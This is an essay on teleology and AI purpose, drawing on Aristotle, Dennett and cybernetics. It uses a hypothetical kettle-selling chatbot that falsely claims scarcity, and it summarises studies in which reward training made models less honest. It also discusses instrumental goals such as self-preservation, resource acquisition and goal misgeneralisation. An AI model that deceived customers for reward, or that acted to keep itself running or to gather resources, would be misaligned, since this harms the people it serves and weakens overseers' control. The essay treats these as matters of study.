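# Whether AI systems can have purposes without intentional mental states

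## What would it mean for an AI system to have a purpose but no intentions?

The purpose of a thing or an action is what it is for. A corkscrew is for opening bottles, and a person walks to the station to catch a train. An outcome explains both the corkscrew and the walk, though only the walker has the outcome in mind. Philosophers call this teleological explanation and contrast it with mechanistic explanation, which describes how parts and their interactions produce a behaviour. The contrast goes back to Aristotle's final and efficient causes.

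People now often describe AI systems in terms of purpose, saying that a chatbot is "trying to" sell or hide something. Can this be true of a system that has no beliefs, desires or intentions? Ordinary grammar makes it hard to think clearly about this question. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents a program as a speaker, and they argue that claims about machine intentions need support beyond the choice of verb. The philosopher Keith Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, keeps the verb "say" but uses it in a loose, harmless sense that covers any way of producing words.

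### How developers build and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units and numbers, called weights, that fix how strongly each unit affects the next. Developers arrive at the weights by training the model rather than writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network learns from billions or trillions of examples. It receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next, which lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). The formula has no term for truth or for a reader, although a network that has learned facts about the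 world will predict text about the world better.

This stage produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. The University of New Mexico's page *How language models are trained* (2026) lets readers compare how two versions of one small model respond to the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" The base version continues the text because nothing in its training marked the message as one side of a conversation.

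Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers may train the model further on chosen examples, and they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a person or program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score, called the reward, can be based on human preferences, an automatic check such as whether code works, or money. This training pushes up the expected reward, whatever the developer has chosen to base it on.

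The weights normally stay fixed when someone uses the finished model. The network takes in the conversation so far and gives a probability for each possible next token. Software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Frankish notes that the chat interface feeds the whole conversation back in at every turn, up to some limit. Many recent systems generate long reasoning before they answer, and agents (models with access to tools such as a web browser) can act as well as reply, but they all still produce text one token at a time.

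### Purpose, function, goal-directed behaviour, intention

"Purpose" is a general term that leaves open whether a mind is involved. A function is a purpose that a part or behaviour has because of its history or use. Either someone designed it or uses it for that purpose, or a process kept it for its effects, as natural selection kept hearts because they pump blood. Philosophers call the second kind a selected function, and a training process that works in a similar way might also produce selected functions.

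A system's function can come entirely from outside it. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, describe a drinks machine whose coin detector accepts American quarters. If the machine is moved to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight and thickness, the detector still enters the same internal state for the same pieces of metal. But an American quarter now counts as a slug, because the owners want the machine to do something different. This is an imposed purpose, which a system has only because its makers, trainers or users gave it.

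A system's behaviour is goal-directed if it reaches the same outcome from many starting points and corrects itself after a disturbance, regardless of who made the system. A thermostat brings a cold room and a cool room to the same temperature, and does so again after someone opens a window. A doorstop has a function but no goal-directed behaviour, because it stays where it lands when someone kicks it away.

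Beliefs, desires and intentions are intentional mental states, meaning that they are about something and can be true or false, or satisfied or frustrated. An intention is the state of aiming to bring something about by one's action. In Frankish's example, people ask a question because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may know it. The definitions of a function and of goal-directed behaviour don't require such states.

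Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, which is much broader than intention. As Dennett and Haugeland put it, "Intentionality is aboutness": a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Beliefs, hopes and hatreds all have intentionality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry explains, whereas an intention is a specific state of mind with a distinctive role in bringing about action. A state inside a language model might therefore be about the number of kettles in a warehouse without the model aiming at anything, so showing that a model represents the world is not enough to show that it intends something.

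### Three ways to predict a machine

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three strategies, or stances, for predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This is hopeless in practice for a whole game, but it is the only stance from which one can predict a breakdown. From the design stance, one assumes that the machine and its parts will do what they are supposed to do. From the intentional stance, one treats the computer as having information and goals and works out the most rational move given both, so an opponent who knows no engineering can still expect it to save its queen.

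*Making the “stance” explicit* pairs each of Dennett's stances with a style of explanation: the physical stance with the mechanical interaction of parts, the design stance with function, and the intentional stance with beliefs and desires. Functional and intentional explanations are both teleological, so an explanation can cite a purpose without citing beliefs. These categories fit neural networks a little roughly. Dennett counted following a program's instructions as part of the design stance because a programmer had given each step a function. Nobody assigned functions to the individual weights of a language model, so tracing its arithmetic is closer to the physical stance, even if the description leaves out physical details such as voltages.

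Frankish applied the stances to a chatbot. Physics is no use for predicting a program with billions of parameters. A user who knows the design can expect a suitable reply, but can't tell which one. Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac's wedding took place, where the bride was that day, and which town an admirer of Balzac should visit. The way to predict the general content of the answers was to attribute to the program the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, likewise find it useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs. Whether having a belief involves anything more than this usefulness is a separate dispute. Dennett's 1971 definition leaves open whether the chess computer really has beliefs; it requires only that ascribing them explains and predicts what the machine does.

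### "Only two left"

In a hypothetical case, an online shop further trains a general-purpose language model on the shop's own sales conversations. The reward is 1 if the conversation ends in a purchase and 0 otherwise. Later, a customer hesitates over a kettle, and the chatbot's reply includes the words "only two left", although the warehouse is full of kettles.

The example is hypothetical because false scarcity has not been a typical fault of chatbots. *DarkBench* (2025), a test for manipulative patterns in chatbot output, leaves it out as uncommon. But the elements of the example have appeared in a real model. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a model that researchers had trained on audience feedback wrote a sales pitch describing a case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description.

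Why did the chatbot say that? Five answers are available.

1. **Computation.** The conversation so far, run through the weights, gave those tokens a high enough probability, and the software drew them.
2. **Training.** Replies of that sort tended to come before purchases, so training made them more probable.
3. **The company's aim.** The company set up the chatbot to sell kettles.
4. **An internal goal.** The model contains a state that represents a completed purchase as the outcome to reach, and this state steers the choice of words.
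5. **An intention to mislead.** The chatbot produced the sentence in order that the customer should come to believe, falsely, that the kettles were running out.

All five claims could be true together, and people easily shift from one to another. But each is about a different thing, so an investigator would have to look for evidence in a different place to check it.

To rerun the computation that produced a sentence, an investigator needs the model's weights, the text of the conversation and a record of the random draws. Every sentence a model produces, including the honest ones, can be explained by such a computation. The explanation becomes informative only when someone alters parts of the network and finds which ones change the output.

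If an AI system's purpose comes from its training history, identifying that purpose requires a comparison of the model before and after training, and some reason to think that the words themselves earned the reward. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, ran an experiment that nearly meets these requirements. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to haggle over groceries, and rewarded it only for its share of the gain from a deal. A second language model, which could see both sides' true price limits, rated honesty from 0 to 4. Honesty fell by 0.35 points when the researchers trained the buyer and by up to 0.72 when they trained the seller, although they never rewarded deception itself.

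A fall in honesty does not by itself show that dishonesty helped the agents, so the researchers also blocked messages and let the agents exchange only price offers. In the condition they tested, the trained buyer's price advantage shrank from about 22 per cent of the available gain to about 1 per cent, which suggests that the advantage had come from the messages. The trained seller kept its higher prices without messages but closed far fewer deals. This is one small model, and honesty scores vary with the judge, but it is the kind of evidence needed to support the answer from training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say in a footnote that they mean "lying" and "believing" as metaphors.

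We can establish the company's aim by reading its documents and interviewing its staff. It can aim to sell kettles without aiming to deceive anybody, and its managers may or may not be appalled when they see the transcript. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) examined about 11,000 shopping websites and found 17 that displayed deceptive low-stock messages. On 16 of them, the stock figure counted down on a fixed schedule, and on the other, a script picked it at random when the page loaded. We know exactly how these messages worked, and nobody would look for an intention in the code. If anyone meant to mislead the shoppers, it was a person who commissioned or installed it.

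An internal goal is harder to establish. A first hint would be that the chatbot tries a different approach when one fails, instead of repeating a stock phrase. Stronger evidence would come from finding the state that represents the purchase, changing it, and seeing the replies change accordingly. It is also unclear whose goal it would be. *The persona selection model*, by the AI company Anthropic, holds that a user is in an important sense talking to a character that the model simulates, and that one can discuss the character's goals as one discusses Hamlet's. The paper leaves open whether training also gives the underlying system goals beyond producing plausible text.

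An intention to mislead requires the most. The system would need some grasp that its claim was false and an aim concerning what the customer believes, and it would have to make the claim because of that aim. Researchers can test the grasp of the facts separately. For instance, the test in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) puts a model in a customer-service role and counts a false claim as deceptive only after the model has shown that it knows the truth. This excludes honest mistakes but doesn't prove the aim, since a system may have the right figure available and produce the wrong one for some other reason.

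It is difficult to infer aims from a conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that an observer can infer what a dog believes about unattended food because the dog's drives are known, whereas it is uncertain what drives a language model has, if any. A dog also acts, but a purely conversational model only produces words, so when two of its statements conflict there may be no action to show which one it believes. Frankish goes further and argues that chatbots have plenty of beliefs but no desire to inform or persuade anyone, only a desire to make suitable moves in a "chat game". This argument depends on the fact that such systems have no needs that communication could serve. It looks weaker for the kettle chatbot, whose training depended on what customers did after reading its replies, though that history is not enough to give it an aim.

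Suppose the company never connected the chatbot to its stock records. The chatbot says "only two left" whether the warehouse is full or nearly empty, and it says so just as readily to a customer who has already paid. The computation ran as described, training favoured the phrase because it sold kettles, and the company wanted kettles sold. If the phrase sold them by giving customers a false belief, this is functional deception, which is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs because doing so brings some benefit. But nothing in the system tracks the stock or the customer's state of mind, so it did not intend to mislead.

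Suppose the chatbot is now connected to the stock records. It uses the phrase only with customers who cannot see the true figure, drops it as soon as the figure appears on their screen, and stops using it once they have paid. That pattern would be evidence of an intention to mislead, but the answers from computation, training and the company's aim would be just as true as before.

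## What are final and efficient causes, and do they apply to AI systems?

The distinction between final and efficient causes comes from the second book of Aristotle's *Physics*, a work on nature and change from the fourth century BC. Aristotle writes that people do not think they know a thing until they have grasped the "why" of it, and he identifies four kinds of answer.

The material cause of a thing is the stuff from which it came and of which it still consists, such as the bronze of a statue or the silver of a bowl. The formal cause is what makes something the kind of thing it is, as the ratio 2:1 makes a musical interval an octave. The efficient cause is the source of a change. A father is a cause of his child in this sense, and a man who gave advice is a cause of what others did on it. The final cause is the end for the sake of which something happens. If someone asks why a man is walking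 and we reply "To be healthy", we think we have given the cause.

The Greek word *aitia*, translated as "cause", covers whatever one can properly cite in answer to a "why" question. Aristotle can therefore call health a cause of a walk, which sounds strange in modern English because the walk comes first and the walker may never get healthy. He also applies the word to the letters of a syllable and the premises of an argument. Stein, in *Causation and Explanation in Aristotle*, notes that English speakers would more naturally talk of reasons or grounds in some of these cases.

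One event can have several causes in this sense without conflict. Aristotle explains a war both by the raid that preceded it, which is an efficient cause, and by the aim of ruling, which is a final cause. Two things can even cause each other, since hard work produces fitness and fitness is what the hard work is for. Que (2025), in *The role of efficient causation in Aristotle's philosophy*, treats the two kinds of cause as complementary, with efficient causes supplying the process that brings about an end. The computation behind the chatbot's "only two left" and the aim of selling kettles are complementary in the same way.

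### Teeth, rain and coincidence

Walks and wars involve people who have an outcome in mind. Aristotle's more controversial claim is that final causes also operate in nature, and he begins his defence of it, in the eighth chapter, with the case against. Rain falls because rising vapour cools and turns to water. The corn grows as a result, but the rain did not fall in order to make it grow, just as it does not fall in order to spoil a crop on the threshing floor. The same might be true of teeth. Perhaps matter alone makes the front teeth sharp and the molars broad, and it is a coincidence that sharp teeth tear food well and broad ones grind it. On this view, creatures whose parts happened to suit them survived, and the rest died out, like the "man-faced ox-progeny" that the earlier philosopher Empedocles imagined.

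Aristotle replies that teeth, like other natural things, develop in the same way always or nearly always, whereas coincidences do not. For example, people attribute frequent rain to chance in summer but not in winter. He concludes that if such things must be either coincidences or for an end, teeth are for an end.

The weak step is the assumption that there are only two possibilities. Something can happen regularly for reasons unrelated to any end, as winter rain seems to. The argument implies that winter rain has a purpose, but the opponent used rain as an example of something without one, and the chapter never explains what is wrong with the example.

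The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* entry gives a better version of the argument. Teeth regularly grow in the way the animal needs, and calling this a coincidence leaves it unexplained. In this version, Aristotle offers final causes as the best explanation of the pattern, which falls short of proving that nature has them. The strength of such an argument depends on how good the rival explanations are, and since Darwin these have included natural selection.

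In the same chapter, Aristotle connects purpose with failure. A grammarian's slip in writing and a doctor's wrong dose count as mistakes because each person was attempting something. He treats deformed animals the same way, as failures to reach an end. If rain had no purpose, it could not fall wrongly. A claim about what something is for therefore implies a standard by which it can succeed or fail, and for machines it matters a good deal where that standard comes from.

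### Spiders and shipbuilders

Swallows build nests and spiders spin webs, neither by craft nor after deliberation, although Aristotle mentions that people debated whether spiders and ants work by intelligence. From there he moves down to plants, which grow leaves to shade their fruit and send their roots down, not up, for nourishment. An earlier chapter makes the general point outright: of the things that happen for the sake of something, some involve deliberate intention and others do not. (The English translation by Hardie and Gaye also has the phrase "purpose implies intelligent reflection", but there "purpose" stands for a Greek word meaning deliberate choice.)

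Aristotle thinks it is absurd to deny that something has a purpose just because we can't see the agent deliberating. "Art does not deliberate," he writes, using "art" to mean craft. The remark sounds false, since builders do stop and think. Johansen, in *From Craft to Nature*, takes it to mean that a craft already contains its method. A baker may wonder how much longer to let the dough rise on a cold day, but she does not normally work out how to make bread. Aristotle writes that if the shipbuilder's craft were in the timber, it would produce the same results by nature.

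Aristotle's account of craft involves little psychology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For him, the most exact efficient cause of a bronze statue is the art of bronze-casting, and the sculptor is a cause only as someone who has that art. Someone makes a model, prepares a mould, then melts and pours the bronze. Aristotle explains these steps by their end, the finished statue, without mentioning what anybody believed or wanted. The sculptor's wishes become relevant when we ask about something peculiar to this statue, such as its style. Aristotle then uses the production of statues and houses as his model for the growth of teeth.

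Johansen reports an objection from the philosopher David Charles that the *Physics* conflates two models of final causation. A conscious agent can notice that circumstances have changed and reach the goal in another way, whereas something without awareness may repeat a fixed pattern whatever happens around it. Johansen answers that Aristotle's comparison was only with craft, which reproduces a fixed form by regular steps. That seems right as a defence of Aristotle, but it means that his comparison leaves out flexibility, which is the main reason people are tempted to say that a machine is trying to do something.

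### Does the future act on the present?

For Aristotle, biting can explain the growth of teeth without being a future event that acts on the present. Stein says that to imagine "ghostly tugs from the future" is to confuse final causes with efficient ones, and Gelber, in *Teleological Perspectives in Aristotle's Biology*, rules out both backwards causation and a divine designer who assigns purposes. The walking man shows why no tug is necessary, since he is walking for the sake of health even if he drops dead on the road and never becomes healthy.

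Two accounts explain what a final cause is when nobody has the end in mind. On Allan Gotthelf's influential reading of Aristotle, which Gelber describes, an acorn has from the start an internal potential for becoming an oak, and its growth is for the sake of the oak because it realises that potential. Hennig (2009), in *The Four Causes*, proposes instead that the end is the pattern that a change follows, including the steps along the way. A beaver that fells trees and arranges the pieces is already building a dam, and if it leaves out an early step, what it does may not turn out to be proper dam-building. An end is not simply whatever comes last on either view. Aristotle mocks a poet who called death the end for which a man was born, arguing that only the best final stage counts.

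Scholars still disagree about whether final causes are causes at all. In 1969 Gregory Vlastos argued that the four "causes" are really four "becauses", and Julia Annas later described them as four types of explanation that cannot replace one another. Gelber says this approach has become less common. Stein points out that the things Aristotle lists, such as pieces of bronze, builders and goals, are not bits of language. We can explain a statue by its bronze because the bronze contributes something to the statue. But Stein leaves open whether the fourfold division is fundamentally a division in the world or in our ways of understanding it. Johnson (2008) argues that Aristotle takes a position between these two views.

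Those who accept final causes as real causes disagree about what an end contributes. Gotthelf held that an acorn's potential to become an oak cannot be reduced to the potentials of its materials. His critics reply that a potential for a specific result is just a feature of the efficient cause, and some of them, including Charles, argue that an end makes its distinctive contribution by being good. Gelber doubts that goodness can make this contribution where no rational agent is present to respond to it. She also thinks the critics' worry rests on a modern picture of efficient causes as colliding billiard balls. For Aristotle, an efficient cause is already the source of a specific change, and the opposite of purpose is chaos rather than mechanism.

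We can say that a chatbot's words were *for* something without settling most of this debate. On the causal reading, some fact about the system or its history must make the claim true, while on the explanatory reading, citing the end must help us understand the words. Both readings require a way to distinguish a purpose from an outcome that just happened to be useful, which is the same problem raised by the earlier example of the teeth.

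### Planted beds, iron saws and a lucky meeting

Unlike spiders and oaks, AI systems do not exist by nature. In the first chapter Aristotle says that natural things have within themselves a source of change and rest. A bed or a coat has no such source insofar as it is a bed or a coat, although its wood or wool does. He borrows an example from Antiphon, an earlier thinker. If someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not a bed. A bed is for sleeping on because people made it and use it for that, not because anything in the wood tends towards sleep.

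Once an end is in place, though, it requires certain materials. A saw is for cutting and must be iron to cut, so if there is to be a saw, there must be iron. Aristotle calls this necessity "hypothetical" because it depends on the end. His opponents reasoned in the other direction, as if a wall came about because heavy stones naturally settle at the bottom and light timber ends up on top. The wall does need stones and timber, but they are there because somebody wanted shelter. Johansen summarizes Aristotle's view as "if the end, then necessarily the matter" and his opponents' view as "if the matter, then necessarily the end".

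Aristotle's notion of chance is also relevant to machines. In his example, a man collecting subscriptions for a feast goes somewhere on other business and meets someone who pays him. He would have gone there for the money if he had known, so getting it looks like the purpose of his trip, but it does not explain why he went. Aristotle reserves "chance" for agents capable of deliberate choice and uses the wider term "spontaneity" for cases like a tripod that falls and lands on its feet, ready for someone to sit on. In this usage, a system without intentions can do nothing by chance, though it may bring about many things spontaneously.

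### AI systems as artefacts

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies these concepts to AI. An instrumental goal is something useful as a means to many different ends, such as money, computing power or, for a machine, staying switched on. Researchers on AI safety have long expected capable systems to pursue such goals whatever their other goals are. Fourie asks what sort of thing instrumental goals are, and he starts his answer with the example of the bed.

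The silicon in an AI system conducts electricity by its own nature, but it has no natural tendency towards answering questions, just as the wood in a bed has no natural tendency towards sleep. Makers and users give the system its ends through design, training and deployment, so its purposes are imposed purposes in the terms used here. A system may have several such purposes because it is a stack of artefacts in which each layer is material for the next. Chips are material for a trained model, and the model is material for a service. A developer might train a general-purpose model to be helpful and honest, and a shop might then train the same model to sell kettles. Fourie notes that ends from different layers can conflict.

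Instrumental goals can then arise in two ways. The first is hypothetical necessity. Suppose training rewards long-range planning and the system then runs where resources are scarce. Acquiring resources may become necessary for the imposed end, even though no designer asked for it. The second is accident. A quirk of the training data combines with an unusual request or an infrastructure fault, and the result looks like the pursuit of a goal but serves none. Fourie thinks this is closer to Aristotle's spontaneity than to chance in the strict sense.

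The kettle chatbot shows both the appeal and the limits of the first explanation. A chatbot whose purpose is to make sales must keep the customer talking until they pay. Nobody has to specify that as a separate aim, since it follows from the purpose, much as the need for iron follows from what a saw is for. The false claim about stock was at most useful, because an honest description of the kettle might have closed the sale. Many of the goals that worry safety researchers are also useful rather than necessary. Extra money or computing power helps with many tasks that don't strictly require it. Showing that a goal is useful for a purpose supports a much weaker prediction than showing that it is necessary.

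An end can also require a means without that means coming about. A saw must be iron, but a smith still has to choose the iron. Similarly, an imposed end may require a means that a system never adopts, because a badly trained system may fail. If the system does adopt it, the obvious candidates for the cause are a training process that strengthened the successful behaviour or a planning process inside the model, both of which are efficient causes. Fourie does not overlook these causes, since he writes of what the system's "learned policy" may come to do, but predictions of the system's behaviour depend mostly on them rather than on hypothetical necessity.

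Fourie's distinction is still useful because it suggests a test. A behaviour that follows from an imposed end should appear in many systems with the same end and a similar environment, and it should fade when someone changes either. An accidental behaviour should appear less consistently. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals, since they are features of complex artefacts and not bugs that engineers can remove. This is slightly too strong given his own premises. He recommends shortening the period over which a system plans, so that it has less need to acquire resources and preserve itself. If that completely removed the need in some system, it would remove the instrumental goal too.

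### Looking for an end inside the network

Fourie places an AI system's ends outside the system. Cox (2024), in *Beyond 'Autocomplete on Steroids'*, looks for final causes in the computation, particularly in attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs how parts of a text bear on one another. A model asked for an opinion piece can predict that the piece will close with a summary of reasons, and this prediction makes it more likely to give reasons earlier. Cox infers that later parts of the text explain earlier ones, just as a driver's destination, Baltimore, explains why the driver turned south.

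To test this, Cox asked Claude 3, ChatGPT 4o and Gemini to write letters to a newspaper in unusual orders. The first task was to write the last paragraph first, the second was to alternate between sentences from the end and the beginning, and the third was to do the same with single tokens. Cox reasoned that a model that only continues text mechanically should do badly at orders that were very unlikely to appear in its training data. One reviewer, who did not know which model had written each letter, rated the letters from 1 to 5. Claude 3 received 4, 3 and 4 on the three tasks, ChatGPT 4o received 2, 3 and 3, and Gemini received 2, 5 and 1. On the last task, Claude 3 wrote the letter backwards from its final word instead of alternating.

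Nine ratings from one person are weak evidence, and Cox calls the results preliminary. A more serious problem is that a model that writes the conclusion first already has it in the text when it writes the opening, so the task requires less foresight than writing an ordinary letter. Cox also counts either outcome as support. He takes success to suggest that the model drafts towards an end, and difficulty to suggest that the task had become too incoherent for purposeful writing. He quotes Claude 3's descriptions of its own planning at length but admits that their status is uncertain. They may only repeat what people have written about such systems.

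The idea may pass the weak test. If a model prepares for the ending of its text, then some present state of the network represents or anticipates that ending and helps to produce the next word, so no future word has to act on the present. But such a state would itself be an efficient cause, so Cox is wrong to treat evidence for either final causality or a mechanistic account as evidence against the other. A closing paragraph also isn't an end in Aristotle's sense merely because it comes last. Cox does not attribute to the models the rich sort of purpose that people have.

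### What the makers did not specify

A carpenter knows what a bed should look like and gives the wood that shape. A language model gets its weights from training, so it may work by procedures that no one had in mind. Its purposes may therefore not have to come from outside it, as a bed's do.

Fourie addresses this objection only in passing. He grants that AI systems may have "rich internal dynamics" and may even modify themselves, but says all this happens within constraints that people have imposed. This asserts the conclusion more than it argues for it. Fourie can find some support in the *Physics*, where Aristotle allows that an artefact may contain a source of its own changes without having that source in virtue of what it is. Aristotle compares this to a doctor who cures himself. The same man is both doctor and patient, but being a patient is not what gives him medical skill.

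Hennig has a better argument. On his reading, a change is natural because the thing's own nature sets the standard by which the change counts as typical or successful, not because the change begins inside the thing. An oak that fails to grow is a poor oak by the standard of oaks, but a machine that stops working has failed only because its designers or users wanted it to work, however much it moves by itself. This is why people speak of the health of plants and animals, but only figuratively of the health of a saw. Similarly, when the chatbot loses a sale, that is a failure because the shop wanted the sale, even if the shop doesn't understand how the chatbot works.

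The unspecified workings do cause a problem elsewhere in Fourie's scheme. He mentions goal misgeneralisation, a known fault in which a system still acts competently but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. This pursuit may work against the imposed end, so it need not be a means to it. It is not an accident either, because it happens regularly, and regularity was Aristotle's reason for denying that teeth grow as they do by coincidence. Fourie could reply that the accident occurred in training, and that the later behaviour follows regularly from the resulting structure. That is a fair reply, but it means that a structure nobody chose, rather than the imposed end, now explains what the system does.

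Aristotle's account therefore allows purposes without minds, as in the spider's web and the roots of a plant, but an artefact's purpose comes from people. A bed is for sleeping on because people make and use beds for that, and a chatbot's message "Only two left" can be for selling kettles because a shop trained and runs the chatbot to sell them. Hennig remarks in a note that if artefacts could replicate themselves, their offspring would cease to be artificial to the extent that outside standards no longer determined their form. Modern accounts of what it takes to have a purpose of one's own look for conditions that a system might meet without replicating itself in this way. The *Physics* allows no such intermediate case for a trained network, whose purpose belongs to people as long as they set the standard for its success.

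## Is behaving as if directed at a goal enough to have a purpose?

Aristotle's comparison between nature and craft left out the ability to reach an end by another route when circumstances change. The physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow put that ability at the centre of their account of purpose in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They classified behaviour entirely by an object's inputs and outputs, ignoring its materials and internal workings, so that the same categories would cover machines and animals. The idea grew out of war work. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state and a goal.

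### Torpedoes, clocks and roulette wheels

Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal, in their sense, was a final condition, reached when the object came to stand in a definite "correlation" with something else, whether a thing or an event, in space or in time. They admitted that this was vague and relied partly on examples. Designers build a roulette wheel so that its behaviour has no goal. A clock serves its maker's purpose, but its hands do not move towards a final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose but can also fire it at random. A homing torpedo, by contrast, has reaching a target as part of how it works, and Rosenblueth and colleagues called such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

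The homing mechanism adds negative feedback. Signals from the goal show how far off the machine is, and the machine acts to reduce that error. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the error is 3 degrees, so the heater comes on and runs until the error reaches zero. If someone then opens a window and the room cools to 18, the heater comes on again. The thermostat needs no information about windows, since anything that cools the room produces the same kind of error. A simple homing torpedo could work similarly by comparing the engine noise on its left and right sides and turning towards the louder one.

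Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that overshoots and then corrects too hard will swing more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, whose hands swing so much when they lift a glass of water that they spill it. They also counted some behaviour as purposeful even though it isn't continuously corrected, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for signals from the frog to alter it on the way. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that a signal from the goal has to start the behaviour but need not keep guiding it.

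"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour under continuous feedback, and says that purpose, in its sense, is independent of causes, "initial or final". Nahas thinks this most likely means that causes belong to the study of an object's inner workings and purposes to the study of its behaviour.

### Too many goals, and goals that do not exist

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the definitions given by Rosenblueth and his co-authors were far too broad. They had defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, so a static object would be behaving whenever things moved around it. Their term "correlation" was just as broad, since in the ordinary sense two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. A clockwork car that crosses the floor and stops against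 the skirting board has reached a definite relation to the skirting board. If that is enough to have a goal, we can find one for almost anything by seeing where it stops.

Taylor also objected that the goal object may not exist. A woman can search her bag for keys that she left at work. Her search has a purpose if anything does, but there are no keys in the bag to send her signals, and no final condition in which she reaches them there. Explanations in terms of desire have an advantage here, because a desire can be about something absent or imaginary.

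Suppose someone lowers a loudspeaker into the sea and plays the sound of a ship's engine, and the torpedo finds the loudspeaker and blows it up. The torpedo's movements fit the goal of reaching the loudest engine noise at least as well as the goal of reaching a ship, so its behavior alone doesn't show that it made a mistake. We would call it a mistake because the navy wanted to sink a ship.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, they remark that there seems to be "little, if anything" in the original paper to which their critic does not object. They did change their scheme in one respect by making room, as Nahas notes, for passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. This was an odd concession, because their critic already thought the definition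 too wide.

Their better argument concerned a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls, rather than a human driver, steered it. Their critic replied by tying purpose to desire and belief, though he allowed that both could be tacit. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

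During the few seconds of the chase, it may not matter whether a murderous driver or a simple tracking device is steering the car, because we can predict its path the same way in either case. But if the man runs into a house, the driver might wait outside or come back the next day, while the device would turn towards the next strongest signal. A more elaborate machine could wait too. A short stretch of behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what produces it, and behaviour across a wider range of situations is better evidence.

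### Persistence, plasticity and a marble

The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for criteria that would exclude the clockwork car without appealing to beliefs and desires. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes two. A process is plastic if it can reach its goal by different paths and from different starting points, and persistent if it stays on course despite disturbances because something inside the system compensates. Nagel's example was the way the human body keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent. He thought a desire-based account was hopeless for cases like this, or for a tadpole growing into a frog.

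A marble in a bowl seems to meet both conditions. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever we release it, and returns there after a push. Nagel excluded it with a third requirement, "orthogonality", which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the compensation must be able to vary independently. A room can stay cold if its heater is broken, so when the heater does come on, it does so because of how someone arranged the system. But a marble can't be on the side of the bowl without being pulled back down.

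Nagel also disagreed with the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that a process is goal-directed because an inner program controls it. Nagel objected that nobody can see the program, yet people reliably judge whether a process is goal-directed by watching it. Okasha answers that this confuses how we usually tell that something is goal-directed with what makes it so. Behaviour could be good evidence of goal-directedness even if goal-directedness consisted in something else. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI systems, whose behaviour is often all that an outsider can observe.

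Even when behaviour has both marks, the outcome it reaches may not be the one that benefits the organism. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, and the philosopher Larry Wright concluded from experiments with artificial lights that their goal is a constant level of light. He thought the function of the movement was to secure a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha considers escape from predators more likely. An observer could learn what the plankton track from their response to lamps without learning how tracking it benefits them.

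### Guidance from a surrounding field

Persistence and plasticity describe a pattern of behavior but don't explain what produces it. The biologist Daniel McShea's explanation is that a goal-directed thing moves inside a much larger field, which directs it. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, apply this to a torpedo that homes in on a ship's noise. The noise spreads through the water, so the torpedo can start from anywhere within range of the noise and still has guidance after a current pushes it aside. A food gradient guides a bacterium in the same way. For a dung beetle rolling its ball away from rivals at night, the field is the Milky Way, which the beetle uses to keep a straight line over rough ground.

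They conclude that mechanisms inside the thing can't be the whole explanation. A sunflower contains the machinery that turns its head, but that machinery has no information about where the sun is until light arrives. This is a useful correction to the picture of a self-contained purposeful machine. (*Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* warns against a related error, which is to credit a part with goal-directedness that belongs only to the whole. Strictly, the thermostat on the wall keeps nothing warm. The thermostat, heater and room do so together.)

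However, a field also surrounds the marble, since gravity guides it to the bottom of the bowl from any starting point. McShea and Babcock reject the view that teleology is all or nothing, so they could accept the marble as a minimal case, but then a great many things have goals. Planning is harder for the theory to explain. One of their examples is someone who decides to clear up pinecones, stops for a snack, deals with a text message and eventually goes outside. They suggest that neural fields might guide such wants, which extends the idea of a field far beyond cases like a torpedo surrounded by sound. A language model that works out a route from a written map raises the same problem.

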